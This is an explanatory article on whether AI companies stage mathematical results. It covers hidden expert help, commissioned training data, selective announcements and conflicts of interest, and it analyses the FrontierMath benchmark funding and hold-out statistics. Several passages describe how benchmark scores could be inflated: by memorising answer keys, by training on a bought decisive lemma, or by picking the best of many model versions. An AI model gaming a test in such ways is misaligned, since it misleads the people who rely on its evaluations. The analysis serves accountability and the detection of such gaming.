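# Do AI Companies Stage Their Mathematical Breakthroughs? Funding, Affiliation and Disclosure in Capability Claims

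## What critics suspect, and the terms needed to test it

AI companies publish solutions to mathematical problems as evidence of what their models can do. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, which the company uses but outsiders cannot run, had disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Both had been open problems, meaning questions with no known answer. Such an announcement contains a mathematical claim, that a theorem is true, and a capability claim, which is a public statement that an AI model can do or has done a certain task. Critics are suspicious of the capability claims, not the theorems, which outside mathematicians have checked and accepted.

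To examine that suspicion, the blogger Nick Drozd stated it in its bluntest form in May 2026: a company secretly gathers a group of mathematicians, has them solve an open problem, and then credits its model with the proof.

Something outwardly similar did happen in spring 2025, when thirty prominent mathematicians met behind closed doors for a weekend in Berkeley, California, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. They were trying to write problems that a chatbot couldn't solve, and its answers stunned them. A secret meeting of mathematicians is weak evidence of a hoax, because a test problem loses its value once its solution gets around.

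Drozd's scenario is also only one of four things people may mean when they call a result staged. The first is that humans wrote the proof. The second is that paid experts supplied solutions or methods for the model's training, to achieve a particular showcase result (a single striking achievement, announced to show what a model can do). The third is that experts helped while the model was working and the company didn't disclose it. The fourth is that the model did the work, but the company chose the target, which successes to announce and when. A company has to lie to pass off a human proof as a machine's, but it can select its successes without publishing anything false.

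### People wrote the proof

For Drozd's scenario to be true, a company would need mathematicians who could solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve, and who would give up the credit, which for a famous problem can make a career. The mathematicians, the staff who hired them and whoever prepared the announcement would all have to stay silent for years. The arrangement would leave behind contracts, payments and probably drafts. The model would also be evidence, because anyone with access could run it on the same problem, or on others as hard, and see it fail. That makes this version the hardest to keep up and the easiest to expose, though only the company can run that test while the model stays internal.

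Computer checking doesn't help here, although announcements often rely on it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer generally checks it, so it has to be written in a language made for the purpose, such as Lean. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use Lean and its main library, issued a certificate titled *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They required the formal statement to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code to compile, the theorem at the end of the code to match that statement exactly, and several independent checking programs to accept the proof.

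None of the four deals with who found the argument. A proof secretly written by human mathematicians would also have passed. The certificate congratulates Alpöge and does not mention Claude; only Alpöge's own letter describes the division of labour. A result's correctness is separate from its provenance, the record of who or what produced it, from which inputs and with what help.

Even on correctness, the phrase "checked in Lean" needs scrutiny, as the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains with a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the file because it only states the theorem and doesn't try to prove it. Mismatches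 between Lean code and the intended theorem also occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem corresponds to a corollary. Xena points out that OpenAI had never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, so a reader who assumed it did because code was present would have been drawing their own inference.

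### Experts' solutions went into the training

The suspicion about training is harder to judge, because companies routinely pay mathematicians for training material, mostly for ordinary reasons that have to do with how models learn.

A model is first trained on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This text, with any problems and solutions the company adds later, is the training data. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. For conversation, the reward usually comes from human preferences, which are noisy. Mathematics allows a cleaner reward. In the standard form, described in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the company holds a collection of problems with reference answers, and the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not.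 Training then pushes the model toward whatever raises its average reward over the collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simple answer-matching as brittle, since a program that expects 1/2 may reject 0.5, and notes that current systems often add symbolic simplification.

A model trained on checkable answers needs some successes to learn from. A common method compares the model's attempts at the same problem, then makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of sixteen attempts are correct, the model can learn from the difference, but if all sixteen fail, there is nothing to compare and it learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this scarcity of positive signals as a central difficulty of such training. Useful problems are therefore at the edge of what the model can do, and that edge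 keeps moving. Problems already on the internet are less useful because the model may have seen the solutions in its training text. So companies need a steady supply of new, hard problems with reliable answers. Where the model never succeeds by itself, a worked solution gives it something to imitate.

The recruiting firm Mercor, in its listing *IMO Experts*, offered $54 to $93 an hour on behalf of an unnamed frontier lab for original problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The work included writing correct solutions with "chain of thought reasoning", a term that in AI usually means the working text a model writes before its answer. The start-up Hillclimb, in a launch notice carried by its investor Y Combinator, advertised data on how elite mathematicians solve problems and said it had negotiated co-authorship for its contributors on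 one project. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning tasks of all kinds. xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

AI companies would buy training material from mathematicians even if they never publicised a mathematical result, so an invoice from a number theorist is weak evidence of staging. To stage a breakthrough, a company would have to pick an open problem, or a small family of them, commission partial solutions or the decisive method, and train the model on these before its attempt. There would then be orders for material in one unusually specific area, dated shortly before the announcement. Contributors might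 recognise their own ideas in the published proof. The model would also do far better on the chosen problem than on neighbouring problems of the same difficulty.

OpenAI denied this version for its May result, describing the model as general-purpose, with no training specifically for mathematics and no targeting of that problem. The denial is specific enough to be proved false, which is a strength, but OpenAI holds the records that would confirm it. There is also a wide middle ground. A model that trains on thousands of expert algebra solutions and then solves an open algebra problem has still solved it, much as a student who attended good lectures would have. The capability claim is wrong if the commissioned material already contained the step that made the problem hard.

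### Experts helped during the run

Human help is not scandalous in itself, and Alpöge disclosed that the Riemann proof involved a lot of it. In a letter reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes leading the work to a setting where two quite different ideas might combine, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasizes Alpöge's contribution instead. He writes that the solution took months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and in his view current AI could not have managed alone. The two differ in emphasis, but both argue from a disclosed account of the human help.

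Critics suspect that when a company says its model worked autonomously, a person may have supplied an idea, or read through fifty attempts and told the model which to pursue. Evidence of this would be in the full logs, which include every prompt, every intermediate output and every point at which a person chose what happened next. An edited chain of thought is weaker evidence than a full log because the editing may have removed those choices.

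What counts as help is partly a matter of convention. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two hobbyists who solved Erdős problems with a public model in the winter of 2025–26. They found that the model made little headway if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to word the prompt to make the problem seem easier. Their prompt contained no mathematical idea, but without their skill in wording it the model would probably have got nowhere. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's claim that a model worked autonomously until the company publishes the prompt.

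Results alone seldom reveal hidden help. One example is First Proof, a test built on ten lemmas (small theorems that serve as steps toward larger ones). The best public models proved two of the ten in the organisers' own trials. Amateurs and professionals then spent a week linking models into networks that checked one another's work, and proved one more. Google and OpenAI solved eight, at least in part. Undisclosed help from experts would produce a gap like that, but so would better unreleased models, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* raises the second explanation, which is easier to accept because companies routinely hold back their strongest systems.

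### The company chose what to show

A company can select its results without deceit by trying many problems, publishing the ones that worked and choosing a favorable time to announce them. Readers can detect this selection if they know the denominator, which is the number of problems or attempts from which the announced successes came. Google DeepMind has given one. Quanta Magazine reports that its agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in work announced in May 2026, so readers can see that it resolved few of the problems it tried. OpenAI said in its own May announcement that it had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many.

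Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which vary widely in difficulty. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023, and AI companies came to treat the catalogue as an informal benchmark. A proper benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare models, so failures count. The catalogue doesn't work that way if a company can choose problems from it and report only its successes. A problem listed as "open" may also have been solved already. On Christmas morning 2025 the two hobbyists announced that a model had resolved Problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

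The kind of problem matters too, since models have done best in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where most Erdős problems lie. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, concedes that it was once reasonable to ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis ended that doubt, because people had named it in advance as the test. This is a good answer to doubts about how the problem was chosen, but it doesn't address how many other famous problems the same effort failed to solve.

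AI companies say they focus on mathematics because it can be checked. OpenAI calls it a clear testbed for reasoning because the problems are precise and a long argument works only if it holds together from beginning to end. The company expects the same skill to carry over to biology and engineering. A speaker at an OpenAI event in March 2026 said the real ambition was to push the frontier of science, and Erdős problems were a litmus test along the way.

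Critics see the companies' mathematical announcements as advertising. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) objects that companies seek publicity "on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate the work, and have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the companies' years of promises about scientific discovery have served as corporate marketing. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) publishes a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, say the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark is detrimental to the field.

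These explanations are more compatible than either side tends to admit. A solved conjecture makes good advertising because it can be checked, so the public doesn't have to trust the company about the theorem. Some of the resulting confidence carries over to claims about the model that nobody outside the company has checked.

### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

All four versions involve money and employment, which people often mistake for proof. A tie is any link between a person and a company, such as a salary, shares, free computing, early access to a model or a friendship. A tie creates a conflict of interest when it could influence a judgement that others rely on, however honestly the person behaves. Bias is an actual tilt in the judgement, which the person may not notice. Fraud is a falsehood meant to deceive.

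Alpöge's letter illustrates the difference between a conflict of interest, bias and fraud. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and the letter is the main public account of how much Claude contributed. That is a conflict of interest even if every word of the letter is accurate. The letter would be biased if Alpöge had unwittingly given Claude too much credit, and fraudulent if Alpöge had invented Claude's part. Alpöge's job is not evidence of bias or fraud. It also has no bearing on the theorem, which the checking programs would have accepted or rejected regardless of who paid the author. To show bias, a critic would have to compare the letter with the working logs and find that it overstates Claude's contribution. To show fraud, the critic would also need evidence of what Alpöge knew.

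## How AI companies pay mathematicians

Alpöge's salary is the closest tie a mathematician can have to an AI company. Hourly fees for writing problems and solutions, usually paid through a recruiting firm, are probably more common. AI companies also pay consultants, give away computing credits, sponsor events and fund grants. The size of a payment matters less to the suspicion of staging than what the mathematician has to keep secret and whether the work can end up in a model's training data.

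### Fees for problems and solutions

AI companies buy much of their expert material from data vendors, firms that recruit specialists and sell what they write. One of the best known is Mercor, the firm that advertised for Olympiad specialists, which hired 30,000 contractors across all fields in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients, according to a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

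Mercor asks for problems at research or competition level in its standing listing, *Mathematics Expert*. Each problem must come with its intended solution and a reference answer for grading a model's attempts. Contractors may also grade proofs that models have written and flag those that reach the right answer by an argument that doesn't prove it. Simple answer-matching misses such cases because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a proof.

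Most contracts from this pool have paid $40 to $75 an hour. Mercor offered PhD students and postdocs $60 to $85 an hour for original graduate-level problems, and part-time researchers $90 to $150 an hour for 8 to 20 hours a week. Its most senior role was *Mathematics Domain Expert*, posted on the job board jobRxiv on 31 October 2026. Mercor wanted people with a faculty post or equivalent to write research-level problems, reference solutions and proofs, at a salary of $180,000 to $280,000. The role is part-time contract work, so this is presumably a full-time annual rate, or roughly $87 to $135 an hour.

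AI companies may recruit professors partly because cheaper experts have more trouble finding tasks that the models can't do. The Information spoke to a linguistics expert who had found three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in summer 2025, the expert found only one or two a week.

Mercor has not always told its contractors which company will use their work. In its standing listing, it tells mathematicians that the invitation to a specific project will name the client. But The Verge and New York Magazine followed a contractor, a writer given the pseudonym Katya, whose managers referred only to "the client". She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software, but they never told her whose model she was helping to train. Mercor may treat mathematicians differently or have changed its practice since.

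Mercor's terms also state that the work won't involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. That should keep a colleague's unpublished proof out of the material, but it doesn't stop contractors from selling their own unpublished ideas.

This work is openly used for training. Mercor tells applicants that their problems will "train and evaluate" frontier models and describes the applicants as part of an AI laboratory's "extended research workforce".

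The nonprofit Epoch AI paid differently for the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI funded. Scientific American reported that mathematicians earned $7,500 for each of their problems that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and could communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn the problems. Participants in the Berkeley weekend, which was part of this effort, finished with ten problems that the model could not solve.

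On those terms, mathematicians earned more when the model failed, so the fee gave them no reason to exaggerate its ability. Paying people to make a model look bad would also be an odd way to stage a breakthrough. The worry about FrontierMath is instead who could see the problems afterwards.

Closed meetings leave outsiders with little information. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025), a guest post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, covers the Berkeley event and another closed workshop, which Google DeepMind held with the Institute for Advanced Study. Hyperbolic quotes from the press had circulated on social media, while the considered opinions of mathematicians were, in the post's words, "curiously absent".

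### Salaries and consultancy

Several of the striking quotes from the Berkeley meeting came from Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia who helped lead and judge it. He told Scientific American that colleagues had described the models as "approaching mathematical genius". He had also given o4-mini a problem that he said experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, and watched it produce a solution in about ten minutes. The article introduces Ono by his university post and mentions only much later that he was also a freelance consultant for Epoch AI. He has since joined Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics.

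That move changed Ono's incentives. As a consultant to Epoch AI, he worked for an organisation that needed problems the models couldn't solve, so o4-mini's success with his problem was a setback that weekend. At Axiom Math, he works for a company that benefits if investors and customers believe AI can do serious mathematics. This is a reason to read what he says about AI now differently from what he said in Berkeley, even if his opinion hasn't changed.

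Ernest Ryu produced his showcase result before he got the job. He was then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, working on a question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard procedure from 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function. A basic method of this kind repeatedly steps downhill, and Nesterov's also carries momentum from earlier steps, so it reaches the bottom faster. Mathematicians knew that on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the method's height approaches the minimum, but they did not know whether its position always settles at one point. If the bowl has a flat bottom, the method might in principle keep drifting among the many lowest points.

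In October 2025 Ryu and his co-author, Uijeong Jang, posted a proof that the position does settle, and wrote that ChatGPT had heavily assisted in discovering the proof. Ryu later took a job at OpenAI.

A later job can influence an earlier statement only if the person already expects or hopes for it. A critic who sees Ryu's post at OpenAI as a reward for good publicity would therefore learn more from the date on which he and OpenAI began talking than from the date he started work. Ryu and Jang also published under their own names and described ChatGPT as an assistant, which is close to the opposite of Drozd's scenario, in which the mathematicians go unmentioned and the model gets the credit. The job does give Ryu a conflict of interest in anything he has said about ChatGPT since taking it.

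Such ties are easy to miss when an academic goes on leave, because a paper or news story may name only the university. Employees must also usually keep their company's unreleased models and training methods confidential. Their knowledge can enter training data more directly than a contractor's, since preparing that data may be part of their job.

### Computing credits and sponsorship

A computing credit lets a mathematician use a company's models up to a stated value without paying. The largest well-documented offer was for the Mathathon, a weekend contest that undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) organised for autumn 2026. Caltech Mathathon (2026), an early version of the event's page, promised a hundred teams "40 hours, $1M+ AI credits" to solve an open problem. The teams would defend their results before leading mathematicians. The organisers planned to award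 some prizes at the event and others after mathematicians had time to verify the work.

That early page listed Anthropic as a supporter but not OpenAI. By September both companies were supporters, with a combined $2 million in credits, or $20,000 per team. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*, writes that it isn't clear how they divided the cost. The earlier total suggests that OpenAI may have contributed up to half.

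On 10 September, Caltech doctoral students and mathematicians from other universities called on the organisers to abandon the event. In the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), whose early signatories include the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, they wrote that AI companies "see research mathematics as an advertising opportunity". They argued that forty hours is too short to understand a problem deeply, solve it and explain the solution, and that unpaid mathematicians would then spend weeks or months checking the results. They added that no realistic future of mathematics gives every researcher $20,000 in credits to prove a result.

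Their most relevant charge is that the companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates. A team would choose the problem, write the prompts and discard the bad attempts, and a company could then advertise that its model solved an open problem in a weekend. This resembles the suspicion that experts secretly help during a run, but the Mathathon was public, so everyone would have known the teams were there. Its sponsors could have misled people only by not mentioning the teams when they described the results.

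OpenAI withdrew the same day. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, acknowledged that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was "disruptive" and said OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians about how to integrate the technology. McKay reported that Anthropic remained a top sponsor and that neither company answered Business Insider's request for comment. By then the contest's question had become how to use AI responsibly to augment human understanding of mathematics. Hundreds of mathematicians eventually signed the letter, according to Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*.

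Credits can also give a company expert judgement that it would otherwise have to buy. When a mathematician works with a model for forty hours, the company receives the prompts, failed attempts and corrections, much of which is the kind of work Mercor charges for. Whether the company may train on them depends on the terms of the account. The signatories did not raise this point.

### Prizes and grants

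Some money for AI mathematics comes from outside AI companies. According to *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a public discussion among users of Lean, the trading firm XTX Markets funds a prize contest for models called the AI Mathematical Olympiad and has paid mathematicians to write problems for it, and it also has a $9 million grant fund for similar work. One participant, Joseph Myers, praised the contest for running models without internet access, on problems that organisers use only once and don't give to the models' developers. Those rules should keep the problems out of training data before the test.

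Myers also described how open mathematicians are about research grants. Anyone can look up the grants in public databases, and mathematicians name their funders in their papers. When a data vendor pays a mathematician $75 an hour, there is no comparable public record.

In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the pledge to mathematicians' anger at the company. Ten days before the pledge, OpenAI had released 722 papers that claimed progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day.

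On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) interpreted the pledge as payment for reading those papers. That would be about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the work itself, telling Euronews, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

If the money does pay for reading, it would partly address the Mathathon signatories' complaint that mathematicians check AI results without pay. It would also give the readers a tie to the company whose papers they are judging. That tie would be weaker if the foundation chose the readers and set their fees without consulting OpenAI. Publishing the reports would also help, although OpenAI and its competitors could then train on the corrections.

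### Has a company bought a proof and credited its model?

No company in the cases above paid people to solve an open problem and then presented the answer as its model's. Companies have paid experts to write problems, supply solutions and grade models' work. Mercor's contractors have to provide a reference solution with each problem, so they couldn't submit an open problem without solving it first. The Mathathon was the closest case, because its sponsors gave people something valuable to use on open problems, but the event was public and the teams' involvement was visible.

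These are only the publicly known cases. A company that wanted to pass off a human proof as its AI's work would be unlikely to advertise the job, and its contracts would be confidential. The cost wouldn't deter it, since a thousand hours at $150, the highest hourly rate in Mercor's adverts, comes to $150,000. The obstacle, as in Drozd's scenario, is finding someone who has the missing idea and will give up the credit.

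A subtler approach would be to buy only the decisive step and train the model on it. In ordinary training, by contrast, a company might buy five thousand solutions spread across algebra and analysis. No single solution matters much. The model learns habits that recur in them, such as checking that a theorem's conditions hold before using it, or trying a small case before the general one. These habits also help with problems that no contractor has worked on, so the model improves across the whole subject.

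Now suppose that a famous conjecture would follow from three lemmas. Two are routine, but nobody can prove the third until a specialist finds a proof. The company buys that proof as if it were a graduate-level exercise, adds a dozen variations, and trains the model until it can reproduce the argument. Then it gives the model the conjecture with no further help. The model derives the routine lemmas, reproduces the proof of the hard one, and completes the proof of the conjecture.

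The logs of that run would contain no human hint. Most contractors would have seen only their own tasks and noticed nothing unusual. Even a specialist who recognised the borrowed step might not know who had bought it, or might be barred from saying so by a nondisclosure agreement.

A company can also target a problem without buying any solutions, by training its model on special cases of the conjecture and rewarding it whenever its proof passes a computer check. The company could then fairly say that the model found the argument itself, but not that it did so without special preparation for the problem.

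The logs of the final run can look the same in all these cases, so the evidence has to come from the training. The best evidence would be the training data, with the dates when the company bought and used each part. An outside mathematician could search it for the hard lemma, including versions in different notation.

Purchase orders alone would be weaker evidence of staging, because companies buy narrow material for ordinary reasons. Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI once asked scores of biology PhDs to summarise laboratory methods for measuring how many different genetic variants affect gene expression. An order for work on one obscure lemma would become suspicious if the published proof depended on that lemma.

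The company could also test the effect directly by comparing the finished model with a copy saved just before it added the suspect solutions it had bought. Developers commonly save such copies during training. The company would run both versions many times on the conjecture and on other problems of similar difficulty. If the finished model did much better on the conjecture but hardly any better on the other problems, the bought solutions would be the likely cause, whereas a similar improvement on everything would more probably reflect general skill. The two versions would need to be close together in training, since other training in between could also explain a difference.

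In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit, who writes a mathematics and physics blog at Columbia, asked for part of this record for OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He wanted mathematicians to demand that the company document which agents and training data it used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when. Woit was mainly concerned with who had the ideas first, but the same documents would help show whether anyone had sold them.

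Outsiders can avoid part of the problem by setting the test themselves. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that the organisers of First Proof uploaded their own solutions in encrypted form and decrypted them only after the deadline, so companies couldn't train on them beforehand. This precaution doesn't work for a famous open problem, where the organisers have no solution to encrypt and the worry is that the company has quietly acquired one.

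Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* reports that the organisers set a fixed date and a 24-hour limit for the second round, and that they want the public to be able to reproduce the results and know the cost. A company can't easily buy solutions to problems it hasn't seen. If its model had solved a famous conjecture but did no better than rival models on new problems in the same area, that would be a good reason to ask for the training data.

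## Who funds and controls the test problems

The worry with FrontierMath is that OpenAI already had the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned its problems and announced a record score on it for its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. A benchmark score is less striking than a proof of a famous conjecture but easier to inflate, because a benchmark comes with an answer key.

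### What contributors knew

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of problems on 8 November 2024. Epoch AI had produced the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, and most would take a specialist hours or days. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check, such as a very large whole number or a matrix, and that had less than a 1% chance of being guessed. The best models of the time solved under 2% of the problems.

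Epoch AI had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and required contributors to maintain secrecy. Most contributors concluded that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the forum post that later exposed the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the post.

Epoch AI eventually explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was still preparing to withhold. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement on 20 December. That day it added a sentence to its paper that thanked OpenAI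 for its support without mentioning who owned the problems or who could read the solutions.

OpenAI's chart for the announcement showed o3 scoring 25.2% and the previous best model 2.0%. On the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. This means OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computing on each answer. OpenAI didn't break the score down by difficulty. About a quarter of the problems were roughly at Olympiad level, so a model could in principle have scored 25% without solving any of the research-level problems the benchmark was famous for.

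In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about the funding. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports the apology that followed. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

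The contract restricted Epoch AI less than the apology implied. It barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, without naming the company. The mathematicians it didn't tell had no chance to refuse because the sponsor was an AI company, or to charge more than they would charge a nonprofit.

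### Did OpenAI use the answers?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at the company, said publicly that OpenAI had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His statement goes further than the verbal agreement, which covered only training. OpenAI holds the records that could confirm his statement, as it does for its denial about its May 2026 result.

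A company can inflate a score without training on the answers by testing several versions of a model, then releasing the one that scores highest and reporting its score. Suppose it builds ten versions, each truly able to solve 25% of such problems, and runs each on the same 300. Chance typically moves each score by about 2.5 percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best score will on average be nearly 4 points too high. Similar models tend to fail on the same problems, so the real effect would be smaller, but a company that tests on the benchmark every week has many more than ten scores to choose from.

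The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained directly or indirectly on the material. OpenAI had not answered a question about training when Meyer published.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. The economist Paul Romer disagreed about the incentive. His *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* argues that in a market where one firm ends up with everything, a lie needs to last only until the firm has an unbeatable lead. His argument is a reason not to rely on reputation alone, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently, but he was wrong about at least the public version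 of o3.

According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI published its test of that version on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code, check its work and try again. OpenAI might also have used an older version of the benchmark with 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used one with 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had tested before release. BusinessGhana adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure as well as the headline one.

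The gap is, if anything, evidence against cheating, though it is sometimes taken as evidence for it. Recalling a memorised answer takes much less computing than finding one, so a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions should have done well even on low-compute settings. The released model got about nine in ten wrong. This doesn't rule out memorisation in the December version, which outsiders never tested on FrontierMath. It does suggest that the 25% score was accurate for an expensive configuration, and that OpenAI's headline was misleading because customers couldn't buy that configuration.

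Exaggerated scores also seem uncommon. Epoch AI ran its own tests of models from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and most of its results closely matched the scores developers had reported.

### What a hold-out can detect

Epoch AI's remedy was a hold-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had learned the solutions to the other problems should do better on those problems than on the hold-out set.

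Whether anyone would notice depends on the numbers. Take 250 accessible problems (an illustrative round figure) and 50 withheld ones. Suppose that the model can truly solve 25% of problems like these and has gained nothing from access. Its scores on the two groups will still differ by luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of that chance difference, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067,

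or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention a difference stands out when it is about twice the standard error, so here the gap would have to exceed roughly 13 points.

Wholesale memorisation would easily pass that mark, for example if a model scored 90% on the accessible problems and 25% on the rest. But if a model that could solve 25% of the problems by itself had also memorised 30 answers it could not have found, it would score about 37% on the accessible problems and 25% on the withheld ones. Its overall score would rise from 25% to 35%, a large gain for an announcement, and the hold-out would fail to reveal the memorisation more often than not.

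Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of withheld problems. Splitting the 300 problems evenly would lower the threshold to 10 points, but it would withhold half of what the sponsor had paid for. Even with unlimited withheld problems, the threshold would be about 5.5 points, because luck also affects the score on the 250 problems that aren't withheld.

The comparison also assumes that the withheld problems are no harder than the others. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard on average, and Besiroglu and colleagues say in a later conflict-of-interest statement that Epoch AI chose the 50 withheld problems at random. If a rival's model shows the same gap even though its developer has seen none of the solutions, the withheld problems are probably just harder.

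Romer raised an objection that applies at any sample size. OpenAI would still receive the statements of the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The model could then learn those solutions too, and the gap would disappear. He is right that the design allows this, but OpenAI would have to commission the solutions deliberately. A hold-out like this therefore protects better against carelessness, such as a benchmark file that ends up in the training data unnoticed, than against deliberate cheating.

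### FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch AI now publishes, alongside its scores, how much of the FrontierMath benchmark OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main part, and 237 of the solutions. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 48 private problems, and OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of them. Epoch AI keeps the statements and solutions for the other 20 to itself, which meets Romer's objection for that part of the benchmark. It also disclosed that OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.4 before release.

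| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3 the standard error is about 7.6 points, so a 10-point gap is compatible with no real advantage or with one of up to about 25 points. The Tier 4 groups are too small for the same formula. In that tier, the model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 11 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If access made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, with better results on the problems OpenAI had access to.

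Results from an older model, GPT-5 Pro, suggest the same thing. It solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were in the withheld group. An even spread would have put three or four there.

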